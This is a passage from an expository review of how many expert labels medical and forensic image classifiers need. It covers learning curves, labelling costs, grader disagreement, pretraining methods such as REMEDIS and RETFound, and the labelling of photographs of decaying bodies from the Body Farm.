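One reason is the size of the visible sign. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Endotracheal Tube Position and X-ray Image Classification* (Lakhani, 2017) compared three tasks in which the relevant part of the X-ray was successively smaller or harder to see. The table shows the AUC of one standard network.

| Task | Training images | From scratch | ImageNet pretraining |
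|---|---|---|---|
| Chest or abdomen | 45 | 0.959 | 1.000 |
| Breathing tube present or absent | 180 | 0.650 | 0.989 |
| Breathing tube too low or well placed | 180 | 0.748 | 0.809 |

Chest and abdominal X-rays differ across almost the whole image, but a breathing tube covers only a thin strip. The label "tube" does not mark where the tube is, which makes overfitting more likely. To judge the tube's position, the network also has to find the point where the windpipe divides, which is often faint. Each test set had only 60 images, so the 0.809 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.92).

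Breast density, the proportion of dense tissue in a mammogram, is visible across the whole image. In *Breast density classification with deep convolutional neural networks* (2017), the average AUC was 0.888 with 1% of the training data, 0.907 with 10% and 0.916 with all of it. A hundredfold increase in labels therefore raised the average AUC by less than 0.03.

More labels cannot help a network detect signs so small that shrinking the image removes them. The earliest sign of diabetic retinopathy is often a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) note in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* that a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less when the photograph is reduced to 299 × 299 pixels, the size used in the 2016 study. At 779 × 779 pixels, it fills about seven.

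Even very large training sets can give uneven results. Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019), in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, trained networks to detect four findings on chest X-rays. According to HealthDay (2019), they had labels for 657,954 training images. On one of the two test sets, the AUC was 0.95 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) but 0.72 for a nodule or mass.

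The number of classes matters because each class needs its own examples. Cho and colleagues' 200 images for each of six body parts came to 1,200 images, and a task with 60 classes would need 12,000 to have 200 for each. Classes without a sharp boundary between them are harder still to classify. Radiologists sort breast density into four grades, and with all the training data the network's AUC was 0.955 and 0.960 for the two extreme grades, but 0.888 and 0.907 for the two in the middle.

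When a disease is rare, experts have to grade more images to find enough examples of it. Only 7.8% of the gradable photographs in Gulshan and colleagues' main test set showed referable disease. For training, they selected more abnormal images, which raised the share to 28.1%. Without this selection, they would have had to grade about 218,000 photographs instead of 60,000 to collect the 17,000 referable images at which performance plateaued. Such selection requires prior information about which images are likely to be abnormal, such as an earlier diagnosis.

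Rarity also makes the test results less precise. The same test set contained about 150 images of severe or worse retinopathy. At one threshold the network detected 84.0% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 75.3% to 90.6%. *Challenges for machine learning in clinical translation of big data imaging studies* (Dinsdale, Bluemke and colleagues, 2021) points out that some diseases have too few patients to build a large dataset.

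Finally, hospitals differ in their scanners, settings and patients. The 20,000 chest X-rays that were nearly enough for Dunnmon, Yi and colleagues came from one institution, as did the test images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues compared networks across three US hospital systems, using 158,323 chest X-rays. They concluded that tests on images from the training hospitals may overstate how well a network will perform at other hospitals.

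How much performance a network loses on images from a new source varies. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which moving a network to images from a different scanner manufacturer or scanning protocol lowered its AUC by 0.05 on average. For tooth decay, *Artificial intelligence for dental caries diagnosis* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives AUCs of 0.76 to 0.98 in controlled studies and 0.53 to 0.57 on outside datasets, barely better than guessing. These ranges combine different studies, so they do not measure how much any single network's AUC fell.

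Another 10,000 labels from the same hospital would do little to fix this problem, just as more X-rays of one patient would add little. A smaller number of labels from several other hospitals would probably help more.

### What a label costs

Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2019) say in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* that the large hand-labelled datasets behind well-known medical systems cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more per task. They say that labelling 5,000 chest X-rays by hand takes a physician months, and that labelling 50,000 takes years.

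A physician who labels for 1,700 hours a year and finishes 50,000 X-rays in one year spends about two minutes on each, or about four minutes if the work takes two years. If labelling the whole set costs $300,000, each label costs $6.

That covers one opinion per image. In Gulshan and colleagues' study, 54 graders graded an average of 9,774 images each, for a total of about 528,000 grades. Even at one minute per grade, this would take 8,800 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The two test sets needed roughly 80,000 more grades because seven or eight ophthalmologists graded each image.

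Outlining a tumour takes longer than naming a diagnosis, because the expert has to trace the tumour's edge on every slice of the scan where it appears. Suppose a tumour appears on 20 slices and each outline takes a minute and a half. Outlining it then takes half an hour for one patient and 500 hours for 1,000 patients. Diagnosing the same 1,000 patients at two minutes each would take about 33 hours.

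Collections of outlined images are correspondingly small. Dinsdale and colleagues note that BraTS, a widely used collection for outlining brain tumours, had training data from 369 patients in 2020. They add that brain imaging researchers commonly consider a thousand images a large dataset.

The hospital may also have to pay for labels more than once. Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues point out that a change in the diagnostic categories, the scanner or the patient population generally means relabelling the training set from scratch. They propose taking labels from written reports instead, which is a form of weak supervision.

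### When experts disagree

Agreement between doctors can look high because most images are easy. In Gulshan and colleagues' main test set, an average of 97.4% of the ophthalmologists agreed on images without referable disease. On images with referable disease, the average was 77.7%, and all the graders agreed on only 19.6% of them. Ophthalmologists who graded some of the training images twice gave the same answer about referable disease 94.0% of the time.

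Krause and colleagues investigated how often specialists miss real disease in such disagreements. Three retinal specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently, then discussed each image they had graded differently until they agreed, a process called adjudication. Individually, they had found only 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy in the final grades. A majority vote of their independent grades found 88%, so the remaining 12% were identified only through discussion.

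Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. Their majority vote differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 images, most often because of a missed microaneurysm (69 images). In 63 of those 69, their grade was too low. Since these errors were mostly in one direction, adding more graders with the same tendency would not remove them.

These mistakes limit how accurate a program can appear in tests. The ophthalmologists' majority vote labelled 207 images as moderate or worse, but the specialists' final answer was milder for 31 of them. A perfect program tested against the majority vote would appear to miss those 31 cases (15%) and to raise 34 false alarms on images where the ophthalmologists had overlooked disease.

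Imperfect labels do not necessarily limit a network to the accuracy of a single grader. Krause and colleagues trained a network almost entirely on ordinary grades, and it still found 97.1% of the moderate or worse cases in the adjudicated test set, partly because they chose a low threshold for flagging images. It wrongly flagged 7.7% of the other images, compared with about 1% for each specialist, and the researchers judged that it performed about as well overall as individual specialists. Training on labels from many graders also averages out their random mistakes.

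Even when two experts agree that a lesion is present, they may draw its edge in different places. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, two experts' markings of decay in dental images overlap little. A network that exactly reproduced one expert's markings would therefore score badly when tested against another's.

### What a small set of better labels can do

Adjudication is too slow for a large training set, so Krause and colleagues used it for the validation set, where they expected it to matter most. They used this set to choose the image size, network design and training settings. It contained 3,737 photographs, 0.22% as many as the 1,665,151 in the training set, which had ordinary grades.

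The table shows the AUC for moderate or worse retinopathy, measured against two versions of the test labels.

| Network | Specialists' majority vote | Adjudicated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design and training data | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| The same with larger images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final network | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with much of the improvement from 0.942 to 0.986, but their experiment does not isolate its effect. The final network also used larger images, a newer design and about 13 times as many training photographs. Larger images alone account for 0.018 of the 0.044 gain. To measure how much the better labels contributed, the researchers would have had to make the same choices again using ordinary validation labels.

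The evidence is clearer that better labels can reveal improvements that ordinary ones hide. For mild or worse retinopathy, whose diagnosis often depends on a few microaneurysms, larger images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against adjudicated labels, but by less than 0.01 against the specialists' majority vote. A developer with only the majority labels might have decided that larger images were not worth the extra computation.

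Gulshan and colleagues found that collecting more expert grades per training image did not improve their network. Extra grades were more useful for checking it. When they evaluated the same network using one grade per validation image instead of an average of 4.5, its measured performance fell by 36% because the labels were less reliable. A hospital with money for 10,000 grades would therefore often do better to collect one grade for each of many training images and several for each validation and test image.

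### When a few thousand labels are nearly enough

Some results suggest that tens of thousands of labels are unnecessary. Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, also separated normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, using ImageNet pretraining and about 8,500 labelled X-rays. Ridley, in *AI can differentiate normal, abnormal chest x-rays*, reports that their system reached an AUC above 0.98 on images from the same source and 0.944 on an outside dataset. The first figure is higher than the AUC Dunnmon, Yi and colleagues achieved with 200,000 X-rays, although the test images differed and may have been easier.

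ImageNet pretraining might explain how so few labels could be enough. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested its effect on models that read photographs of the retina, again to detect referable diabetic retinopathy. They trained ResNet-50, a standard network with about 24 million weights, with and without pretraining. The table gives the AUC.

| Labelled photographs | From scratch | ImageNet pretraining |
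|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| 10,000 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 50,000 | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| 100,000 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
| About 250,000 | 0.964 | 0.967 |

With pretraining, a model trained on 5,000 labels performed about as well as one trained on 28,000 labels without it, estimated by interpolation. At 100,000 labels, the advantage had almost disappeared. On chest X-rays, with more than 200,000 training images, pretraining improved performance on some findings and slightly reduced it on others.

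Some of the benefit of pretraining at 5,000 labels came from making up for a poor choice of network. ResNet-50 was designed for over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A simpler network about a third of its size reached 0.936 from scratch with 5,000 labels, and pretraining raised this only to 0.939. The pretrained ResNet-50 was still the best option, but the smaller network without pretraining scored only 0.010 below it, compared with 0.024 for ResNet-50 without pretraining.

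Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the network was reusing what it had learned from photographs. They gave a new network random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the pretrained ones. These weights were a suitable size but held nothing learned from photographs. With 10,000 labels, the new network's AUC was 0.944, so it gained about three quarters of the benefit of pretraining. Other tests suggested that the useful knowledge from photographs was mostly limited to the lowest layers. Pretraining also made training much faster, partly because the weights were a suitable size.

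Pretraining may matter more with fewer than 5,000 labels, a range Raghu and colleagues did not test. In Lakhani's study, pretraining raised the AUC for detecting a breathing tube from 0.650 to 0.989 with 180 labelled X-rays. But this also required adding altered copies of the images, such as rotated and distorted versions. Without them, the pretrained network reached only 0.636.

A system with a high AUC can still produce many false positives. Gulshan and colleagues' networks also started from ImageNet pretraining, but with 2,073 photographs their specificity was only 61% of what it was with the full training set. If the full-set specificity was about 93%, as on the main test set, a network trained on the smaller set would wrongly refer about 43 of every 100 eyes without referable disease, compared with 7 for one trained on the full set. A few thousand labels may be enough to rank the most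 suspicious images first for a radiologist, but a screening programme that has to catch nearly every case can need many more.

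## Does pretraining on unlabelled images reduce the medical labels needed?

Hospitals store millions of images that nobody has labelled for training. Since 2021, several groups have pretrained networks on such images before fine-tuning them on a smaller labelled set. Developers reported that three of these networks needed 50% to 94% fewer labels. In later comparisons, the advantage was clear mainly for difficult tasks with at most a few hundred labels, and was small or absent for many others.

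### The first claims, from 2021 to 2023

Azizi, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classifications*, trained a network at Google to recognise 26 common skin conditions, with a 27th class for everything else. They first used SimCLR, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image, on ImageNet photographs without their labels and then on 454,295 unlabelled photographs of skin. Next, they trained the network to match different photographs of the same patient's condition, so it also learned to ignore real changes of angle and lighting. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 15,340 cases that dermatologists had labelled.

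The network trained with labels for 20% to 30% of these cases (about 3,100 to 4,600) matched one that had ordinary supervised ImageNet pretraining and was then trained with all the labels. The table shows the accuracy with all the labels.

| Pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 63.4% |
| ImageNet without labels (SimCLR) | 66.4% |
| The same, then unlabelled skin photographs | 69.4% |
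| The same, then pairs from one patient | 70.0% |
| 14 million photographs with labels | 68.5% |

Almost half of the 6.7-point gain came before the network had processed any skin photographs. The last row shows a larger network trained on about ten times as many labelled photographs as ordinary ImageNet pretraining uses. It came within 1.6 points of the best result, so the saving in labels would probably have been much smaller if measured against this network. On chest X-rays the two networks had nearly equal AUCs, 0.772 and 0.773.

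Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, extended the approach to six tasks under the name REMEDIS. A journal version, *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging*, followed in 2023. REMEDIS does use labels in pretraining. It starts from a network trained on the 300 million web images that Sun and colleagues had used, whose labels took little effort to produce, and then applies SimCLR to unlabelled medical images. The sets of medical images ranged from 207,032 skin photographs to 50 million patches of tissue slides.

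The test imitates a hospital that adopts a system developed elsewhere. The researchers fine-tuned REMEDIS on labels from one site, then added labels from a second site with different patients or equipment. They counted how many of the added labels REMEDIS needed to match a comparison network that had the same web pretraining and all the second site's labels, but no training on unlabelled medical images. The last two columns show the AUC with none and with all of the second site's labels, except for skin conditions, where they show how often the right answer was among the network's three best guesses.

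| Task | Labelled images at second site | Needed by REMEDIS | Comparison network | REMEDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 17,322 | 5,744 | 0.755 to 0.844 | 0.763 to 0.864 |
| Macular oedema (swelling of the retina) | 2,524 | 182 | 0.718 to 0.755 | 0.731 to 0.816 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 27,978 | 4,700 | 0.785 to 0.825 | 0.798 to 0.835 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes (tissue slides) | 17,904 | 1,032 | 0.791 to 0.905 | 0.876 to 0.958 |
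| Survival of bowel cancer (tissue slides) | 3,873 | 548 | 0.664 to 0.760 | 0.712 to 0.798 |
| Breast cancer (mammograms) | 17,178 | 1,489 | 0.711 to 0.734 | 0.725 to 0.750 |

The savings range from 67% for skin conditions to 94% for lymph nodes, but they count only labels from the second site. For macular oedema, the 182 labelled photographs from Australia were in addition to a labelled collection of 6,039 from Thailand. One passage in the paper says that REMEDIS needed no new labels for chest X-rays and mammograms, but the AUCs contradict this.

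Azizi, Culp and colleagues also estimate that REMEDIS would save more than 5,000 hours of clinicians' time. They calculated this by multiplying the number of images by typical reading times. But most of the second-site labels came from sources other than a clinician reading the image. The skin and breast cancer labels came from biopsies, the macular oedema labels from another kind of eye scan, the X-ray labels from written reports and the survival labels from years of follow-up.

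Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) introduced RETFound in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*. They pretrained it with MAE, which trains a model to predict hidden patches of an image, first on ImageNet without labels and then on 904,170 photographs of the retina. A second version used 736,442 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Most of the images came from 37,401 patients with diabetes at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

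The researchers compared RETFound with three networks of the same design. One was pretrained with supervision on 14 million labelled photographs, one with MAE on ImageNet alone, and one with MAE on retinal images alone. RETFound outperformed them with only 10% of the labels when predicting from a retinal image who would develop heart failure or have a heart attack within three years. It needed 45% to 50% of the labels to match them at grading diabetic retinopathy.

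Even with all the labels, the predictions about the heart were modest, with an AUC of 0.794 for heart failure and 0.737 for heart attacks. Age differences also make these results harder to interpret. In one version of the heart attack test, the patients who had an attack were on average 5.3 years older than the others, and a formula that used only age reached an AUC of 0.63, higher than both networks pretrained only on ImageNet. RETFound remained accurate when the researchers chose controls closer in age, which suggests that it used more than signs of ageing.

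### RETFound against other networks

Yew, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation*, compared RETFound with three networks of other designs, all with supervised pretraining on everyday photographs: ResNet-50, which dates from 2015, and the newer ViT-base and SwinV2. Two of RETFound's developers, Yukun Zhou and Pearse Keane, co-wrote the study, so it is not fully independent, but they had no obvious reason to understate RETFound's performance. The team fine-tuned every network for seven diseases, with training sets ranging from the full datasets down to 100 images, half of which showed the disease.

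With the full datasets, the AUC on the four eye tasks was 0.938 to 0.966 for RETFound and 0.914 to 0.965 for the other networks. With 100 images, the networks still did about equally well at detecting cataract and visual impairment caused by eye disease. With few labels, RETFound beat ResNet-50 at detecting diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma. It had no statistically significant advantage over SwinV2, but this doesn't prove that the two were equal. For glaucoma, with 400 images or fewer, RETFound's AUC ranged from 0.738 to 0.990 across the test sets and SwinV2's from 0.646 to 0.947.

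RETFound did better on diseases outside the eye, which can leave faint traces in the blood vessels of the retina. The table shows the AUC after fine-tuning on 100 images.

| Disease | RETFound | SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.648 | 0.580 |
| High blood pressure | 0.705 | 0.648 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.822 | 0.778 |

ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.612 for diabetes and 0.634 for high blood pressure. With the full datasets, RETFound no longer had a distinct advantage. Its accuracy also fell on people unlike those in the Singaporean training data. On images from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, its AUC for high blood pressure was between 0.599 and 0.622 after fine-tuning on 400 images or fewer. RETFound therefore needed fewer labels for these tasks, but an AUC of 0.6 is of little use in a clinic.

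Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, tested 12 or 13 networks on each of four tasks that all had plenty of labels. RETFound has 303 million weights, while the best networks with ImageNet pretraining have 28 or 29 million. The table gives the accuracy.

| Task | Images | From scratch (average) | Best with ImageNet | Best RETFound |
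|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions on OCT scans | 24,000 | 91.8% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Macular oedema | 2,264 | 87.4% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Glaucoma | 114,381 | 81.5% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Five grades of diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | 48.7% | 69.6% | 71.2% |

The researchers concluded that RETFound is worth the resources it needs only for grading diabetic retinopathy, where neighbouring grades look alike and the severe ones are rare. Even this is uncertain, because they trained with a single random seed and reported each network's best accuracy on the validation set, so a lead of 1.5 points could be partly luck. *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound* also reports nearly equal results for RETFound and ResNet-50 in finding signs of disease such as drusen, small deposits under the retina.

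These comparisons were between unlabelled retinal images and labelled photographs. In *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead compared RETFound with DINOv2, which learned without labels from 142 million everyday images. They fine-tuned three sizes of DINOv2 in the same way as RETFound. The table shows the AUC of RETFound and the best DINOv2 network.

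| Task | RETFound | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy, first Indian dataset | 0.944 | 0.952 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, second Indian dataset | 0.823 | 0.850 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, French dataset | 0.883 | 0.906 |
| Glaucoma | 0.940 | 0.958 |
| Heart failure within three years | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Heart attack within three years | 0.732 | 0.711 |
| Stroke within three years | 0.754 | 0.714 |

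The pattern was broadly the same with 10% of the labels, except that the networks performed about equally well on glaucoma. The confidence intervals for the last three rows overlap considerably, but RETFound also performed better for all three diseases on UK Biobank images. Its AUC on those images was only 0.586 to 0.674.

DINOv2 had about 160 times as many pretraining images as the photograph version of RETFound had retinal images, but it also learned by self-distillation instead of MAE, which may explain part of the difference. In *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging*, Gong, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared pretraining methods using networks of the same size, all pretrained on ImageNet. They tested the networks on photographs that cover most of the retina. Supervised pretraining and self-distillation both beat MAE when the pretrained weights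 were fixed and only a small network on top was trained, but the gap shrank considerably when part of each pretrained network was fine-tuned. In Isztl and colleagues' comparison, the model that ranked first at grading retinopathy was a later version of RETFound that used DINOv2's method, and the MAE version was not among the top five.

Pretraining is expensive, but it needs to be done only once. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* puts the cost of RETFound's final training run at more than $10,000, and describes a competing model that needed 400 times less computation. At $6 per label, $10,000 would buy about 1,700 labels. Since RETFound is public, a hospital has to pay only for fine-tuning, which took about 1.2 hours for 1,000 images on one modest graphics processor.

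### Which unlabelled images help

In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) pretrained the same small network on 100,000 images of different kinds, using a method similar to MAE, then fine-tuned every network on 75,312 labelled chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table shows their AUC on other NIH X-rays and on X-rays from Vietnam and Stanford.

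| Pretraining | NIH | Vietnam | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.625 |
| ImageNet with labels | 0.778 | 0.807 | 0.725 |
| Unlabelled chest X-rays from Boston | 0.797 | 0.905 | 0.741 |
| ImageNet, then the Boston X-rays | 0.804 | 0.914 | 0.749 |
| ImageNet, then unlabelled retinal OCT scans | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| ImageNet, then unlabelled chest CT slices | 0.761 | 0.770 | 0.719 |

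Further pretraining on unlabelled chest X-rays made the network better at reading chest X-rays, especially those from Vietnam. Further pretraining on retinal scans or CT slices made it slightly worse at this than ImageNet pretraining alone. Krones suggests that the network lost some of what it had learned from photographs. CT slices gave the worst results although they show the same organs as chest X-rays, perhaps because neighbouring slices of one scan are so similar that 100,000 slices contain much less variety than 100,000 X-rays.

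Pretraining on unrelated images is still much better than no pretraining. When Krones started from random weights, pretraining on retinal scans alone raised the AUC on NIH X-rays from 0.648 to 0.774, about 85% of the gain from pretraining on chest X-rays. So a study that compares its method only with training from scratch can report a large benefit that has little to do with which medical images it used.

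The network's design mattered too. A ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining reached 0.803 on the NIH X-rays, which matched the best network in the table. It did worse on the X-rays from Vietnam (0.852) and Stanford (0.712), so here the main benefit of the unlabelled X-rays was better performance at other hospitals. Every network in this study had the same 75,312 labels, so the results show gains in accuracy, not how many labels the pretraining would save.

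The benefit of pretraining on the same unlabelled images can also depend on the training target. In their study of brain scans, Ergün and colleagues added a second loss to MAE that penalises errors in fine detail. On one collection of scans, the AUC for telling Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing rose from 0.866 to 0.945. For mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes Alzheimer's and changes the brain less, the AUC barely changed, from 0.780 to 0.774. The Alzheimer's gain may be somewhat inflated, because plain MAE's results varied widely between the five parts of the data, but a second collection showed a similar rise, from 0.761 to 0.841. For autism, the AUC was below 0.6 with or without the second loss.

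### How the advantage changes as labels are added

Hommyo, Tsuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Study of Data Requirements for Self-Supervised Learning*, looked for the number of labels at which the advantage disappears. They pretrained small networks on 112,120 unlabelled chest X-rays with SimCLR and two related methods, then fine-tuned them either to separate normal from abnormal X-rays or to detect pneumonia in children. With 20 labelled X-rays, SimSiam, the best of the three methods, was clearly ahead of ImageNet pretraining at separating normal from abnormal X-rays. It was still ahead with 50, but from 100 onwards the difference was negligible. The pattern was similar for pneumonia, with smaller differences.

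SimSiam's accuracy averaged more than 70% with four labelled X-rays. Guessing would give 50% on the normal-or-abnormal task, but always answering "pneumonia" would give 62.5% on the pneumonia task, so 70% is a small improvement there. The researchers also used 20 labelled X-rays for validation, five times as many as for training.

They also reduced the number of unlabelled images. With 10,000 X-rays instead of 112,120, pretraining worked about as well for pneumonia, but results on the other task were roughly 5 percentage points lower when labels were fewest. With 1,000 or 100 X-rays, pretraining worked clearly worse. A single large hospital could collect 10,000 chest X-rays, but it may be impossible to collect that many of a rare type of scan.

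On tissue slides, pretraining can go from helping to hurting once there are enough labels. In *Dealing with Label Scarcity in Computational Pathology*, Dercksen, Bulten and Litjens (2019) trained an autoencoder with a 128-number embedding on 100,000 unlabelled patches from prostate slides. With the autoencoder fixed, they trained a single layer on the embeddings to recognise tumour tissue. For comparison, they trained a network of the same type from scratch on only the labelled patches.

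In one version the autoencoder rebuilt the patch it was given. In the other it predicted how the same tissue would look with a second stain, which highlights the cells lining the glands. The second stain requires laboratory work but no pathologist. The table shows the F1 score, which is high only if a network finds most of the tumour patches and raises few false alarms.

| Labelled patches | Autoencoder, same stain | Autoencoder, second stain | Supervised from scratch |
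|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

With 500 labelled patches, the autoencoder did much better than the supervised network. With 1,000 the supervised network had nearly caught up, and with 100,000 it was far ahead. The autoencoder's scores hardly changed after 1,000 labels, because more labels could improve only the last layer. If the embedding's 128 numbers leave out a detail that distinguishes tumour from healthy tissue, the last layer can't recover it, however many labels are added. Fine-tuning the whole network would remove this limit, so the result is evidence against fixed embeddings more than against pretraining on unlabelled images.

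The advantage at 500 labels is also less impressive than it looks. Half of the test patches showed tumour, so a program that flagged every patch would score 0.67. The autoencoder scored a little above this, at 0.75, while the supervised network scored only 0.58. The labelled patches were also not independent, since they all came from 62 slides, which works out to about 1,600 patches per slide when 100,000 are used.

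In the REMEDIS study, some of the largest gains from unlabelled images came on tissue slides. For cancer in lymph nodes, REMEDIS still scored 0.053 higher than the comparison network when both had all the second site's labels. REMEDIS used 50 million unlabelled patches from 32 types of cancer, far more than the prostate study, and the researchers fine-tuned its network instead of keeping it fixed.

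### Why the published savings differ

A percentage of labels saved depends on the slope of the learning curve as well as on the quality of the pretraining. Suppose that error follows a power law with exponent b and no floor, and that pretraining cuts the error by a share r at every number of labels. Then

share of labels saved = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/b)

If pretraining removes 10% of the errors, it reduces the labels needed by 19% when b = 0.5, 30% when b = 0.3 and 65% when b = 0.1. The reduction is larger when b is small because the curve is nearly flat, so achieving even a slight improvement through labelling alone would take many more labels.

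In the REMEDIS study's mammogram task, for example, training on all 17,178 labelled images from the second site raised the comparison network's AUC by only 0.023, from 0.711 to 0.734. REMEDIS scored 0.725 without any of those images, so it needed only another 0.009 to match the comparison network's 0.734. It did so with 1,489 images, which counts as a saving of 91%. The saving for lymph nodes was similar, at 94%, but there the labels raised the comparison network's AUC by much more, 0.114.

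The choice of comparison network can change the figure just as much. Azizi, Culp and colleagues calculated how many labels from a second site each network needed to reach the lower end of radiologists' performance on chest X-rays. REMEDIS needed 1,179, the network pretrained on 300 million web images needed 2,630, and one with ordinary ImageNet pretraining needed 11,959. REMEDIS therefore needed 55% or 90% fewer labels, depending on which network it replaces. Likewise, RETFound's accuracy at grading diabetic retinopathy was 22 points above the average for training from scratch but only 1.5 points above the best network with ImageNet pretraining.

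How much retinal pretraining helps depends on the difficulty of the task. Cataract and macular oedema have visible signs that a network can detect with features learned from ordinary photographs, so retinal pretraining adds little even when labels are few. High blood pressure leaves subtler signs, and RETFound's pretraining on retinal images helped there. But accuracy on such tasks may stay too low for clinical use, even when a pretrained network reaches it with 90% fewer labels.

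Stronger models for comparison have also become available since the first claims, and none of the three early studies compared its network with DINOv2. On the French retinopathy dataset, Hou and colleagues found that DINOv2 had an AUC of 0.906 with all the labels, compared with 0.883 for RETFound, and that DINOv2's AUC stayed fairly stable as they removed labels. A hospital that switched from DINOv2 to RETFound for this task would save no labels and would probably need more.

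## What happens in forensic work, where few people can supply labels?

Forensic laboratories, like hospitals, depend on a few trained specialists for many of their labels. Outsiders are also often not allowed to see the material, and in real cases nobody may ever learn the right answer. Researchers have mostly tried to get more out of each hour of expert time. In a 2026 study of tiny traces on adhesive tape, pretraining cut the expert-marked area needed for a given accuracy to about a quarter. But ImageNet pretraining, which relies on labels, gave most of the improvement on its own.

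### Why forensic labels are scarce

Budka, Wahid-Ul-Ashraf and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multilabel CNN for Forensic Footwear Impression Descriptor Identification*, estimate that 25 to 30 people in England and Wales can classify shoe prints by the national standard. About 123,000 police officers might need their classifications.

The ImageNet team could pay anyone online to label its pictures. Mousavi, Nabati and colleagues (2019), in *Machine-Assisted Annotation of Forensic Imagery*, ruled out using online workers to label photographs of decaying bodies, because the images are graphic and the dead must remain anonymous.

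Casework often lacks a reliable answer to use as a label. If an examiner matches a fingerprint from a burglary to a suspect, a conviction only weakly confirms the match, because the court may have relied on it. Researchers can get certain labels by making their own samples, for example by firing known guns, but these samples may be cleaner than those from crime scenes. *Biological Sex Determination in Cadavers Using Deep Learning Algorithms* (2026) warns that networks trained on narrow datasets often fail to generalise to real casework.

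### A million photographs of decaying bodies

At the University of Tennessee's outdoor research facility, known as the Body Farm, scientists study how donated bodies decay, which helps investigators estimate when somebody died. According to *ICPUTRD* (Nau, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), the facility receives about 100 donors a year, and staff have photographed them regularly since 2011. By 2019 the collection held over a million photographs, but researchers could not search it for features such as mould or mummified skin.

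Four forensic experts had annotated 2,865 of the photographs, less than 0.3% of the collection. They drew rectangles instead of outlines. The annotations were also incomplete, because the experts could leave out features they were not studying or did not know well. Marking everything was unrealistic, since one photograph may show tens of thousands of maggots. The experts also used different words for the same thing, such as "mummified skin" and "mummification", and had to agree on a list of terms.

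Mousavi and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, a standard program for finding and outlining objects, on these photographs. They describe its performance as "extremely poor", even with pretraining, and blame the incomplete annotations, the rough rectangles and the small number of examples per feature. Missing annotations can be especially harmful to a detector because, if an expert marks one group of maggots but not another, training treats the unmarked group as background and penalises the network for finding it.

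The team then tried a simpler approach, in which they cut out the marked rectangles and trained a network to recognise eight common features in them. A program applied this network to new photographs square by square, and joined neighbouring squares classified the same way into a region that an expert could accept or reject. For the test, an expert spent about three hours carefully outlining the eight features in 46 photographs.

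With ImageNet pretraining, the program found 59% of the expert-marked pixels, up from 28%, but only 15% of the pixels it marked were correct, down from 30%. Adding "background" as a ninth class lowered the first figure to 45% and raised the second to 26%. Suggestions of this quality may help an expert choose where to look, but they are too inaccurate to use as labels without checking.

### Plud, a loop of clustering and correction

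The same group also tried sorting photographs without labels (Mousavi, Lee and colleagues, 2020, *An Analytical Workflow for Clustering Forensic Images*). A network pretrained on ImageNet turned each photograph into an embedding, and a clustering program grouped the embeddings. The groups matched neither body parts nor stages of decay, and only 64% of the photographs fitted the group they were in. Adding three numbers about the weather since the body's arrival raised this to 89%. The weather data required no human labelling, but all 8,507 photographs came from two donors, so the result may not hold for the whole collection.

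Mousavi, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning of Semi-Supervised Clustering and Classification for Labeling Uncurated Data*, then built a system called Plud, in which an expert corrects the groups:

1. A network pretrained on ImageNet turns each photograph into an embedding, and a clustering program groups similar ones.
2. The expert views one group at a time, clicks on the photographs that do not belong, and gives the rest a single label.
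3. A classifier trains on these labels and then labels a new batch of 1,000 photographs.
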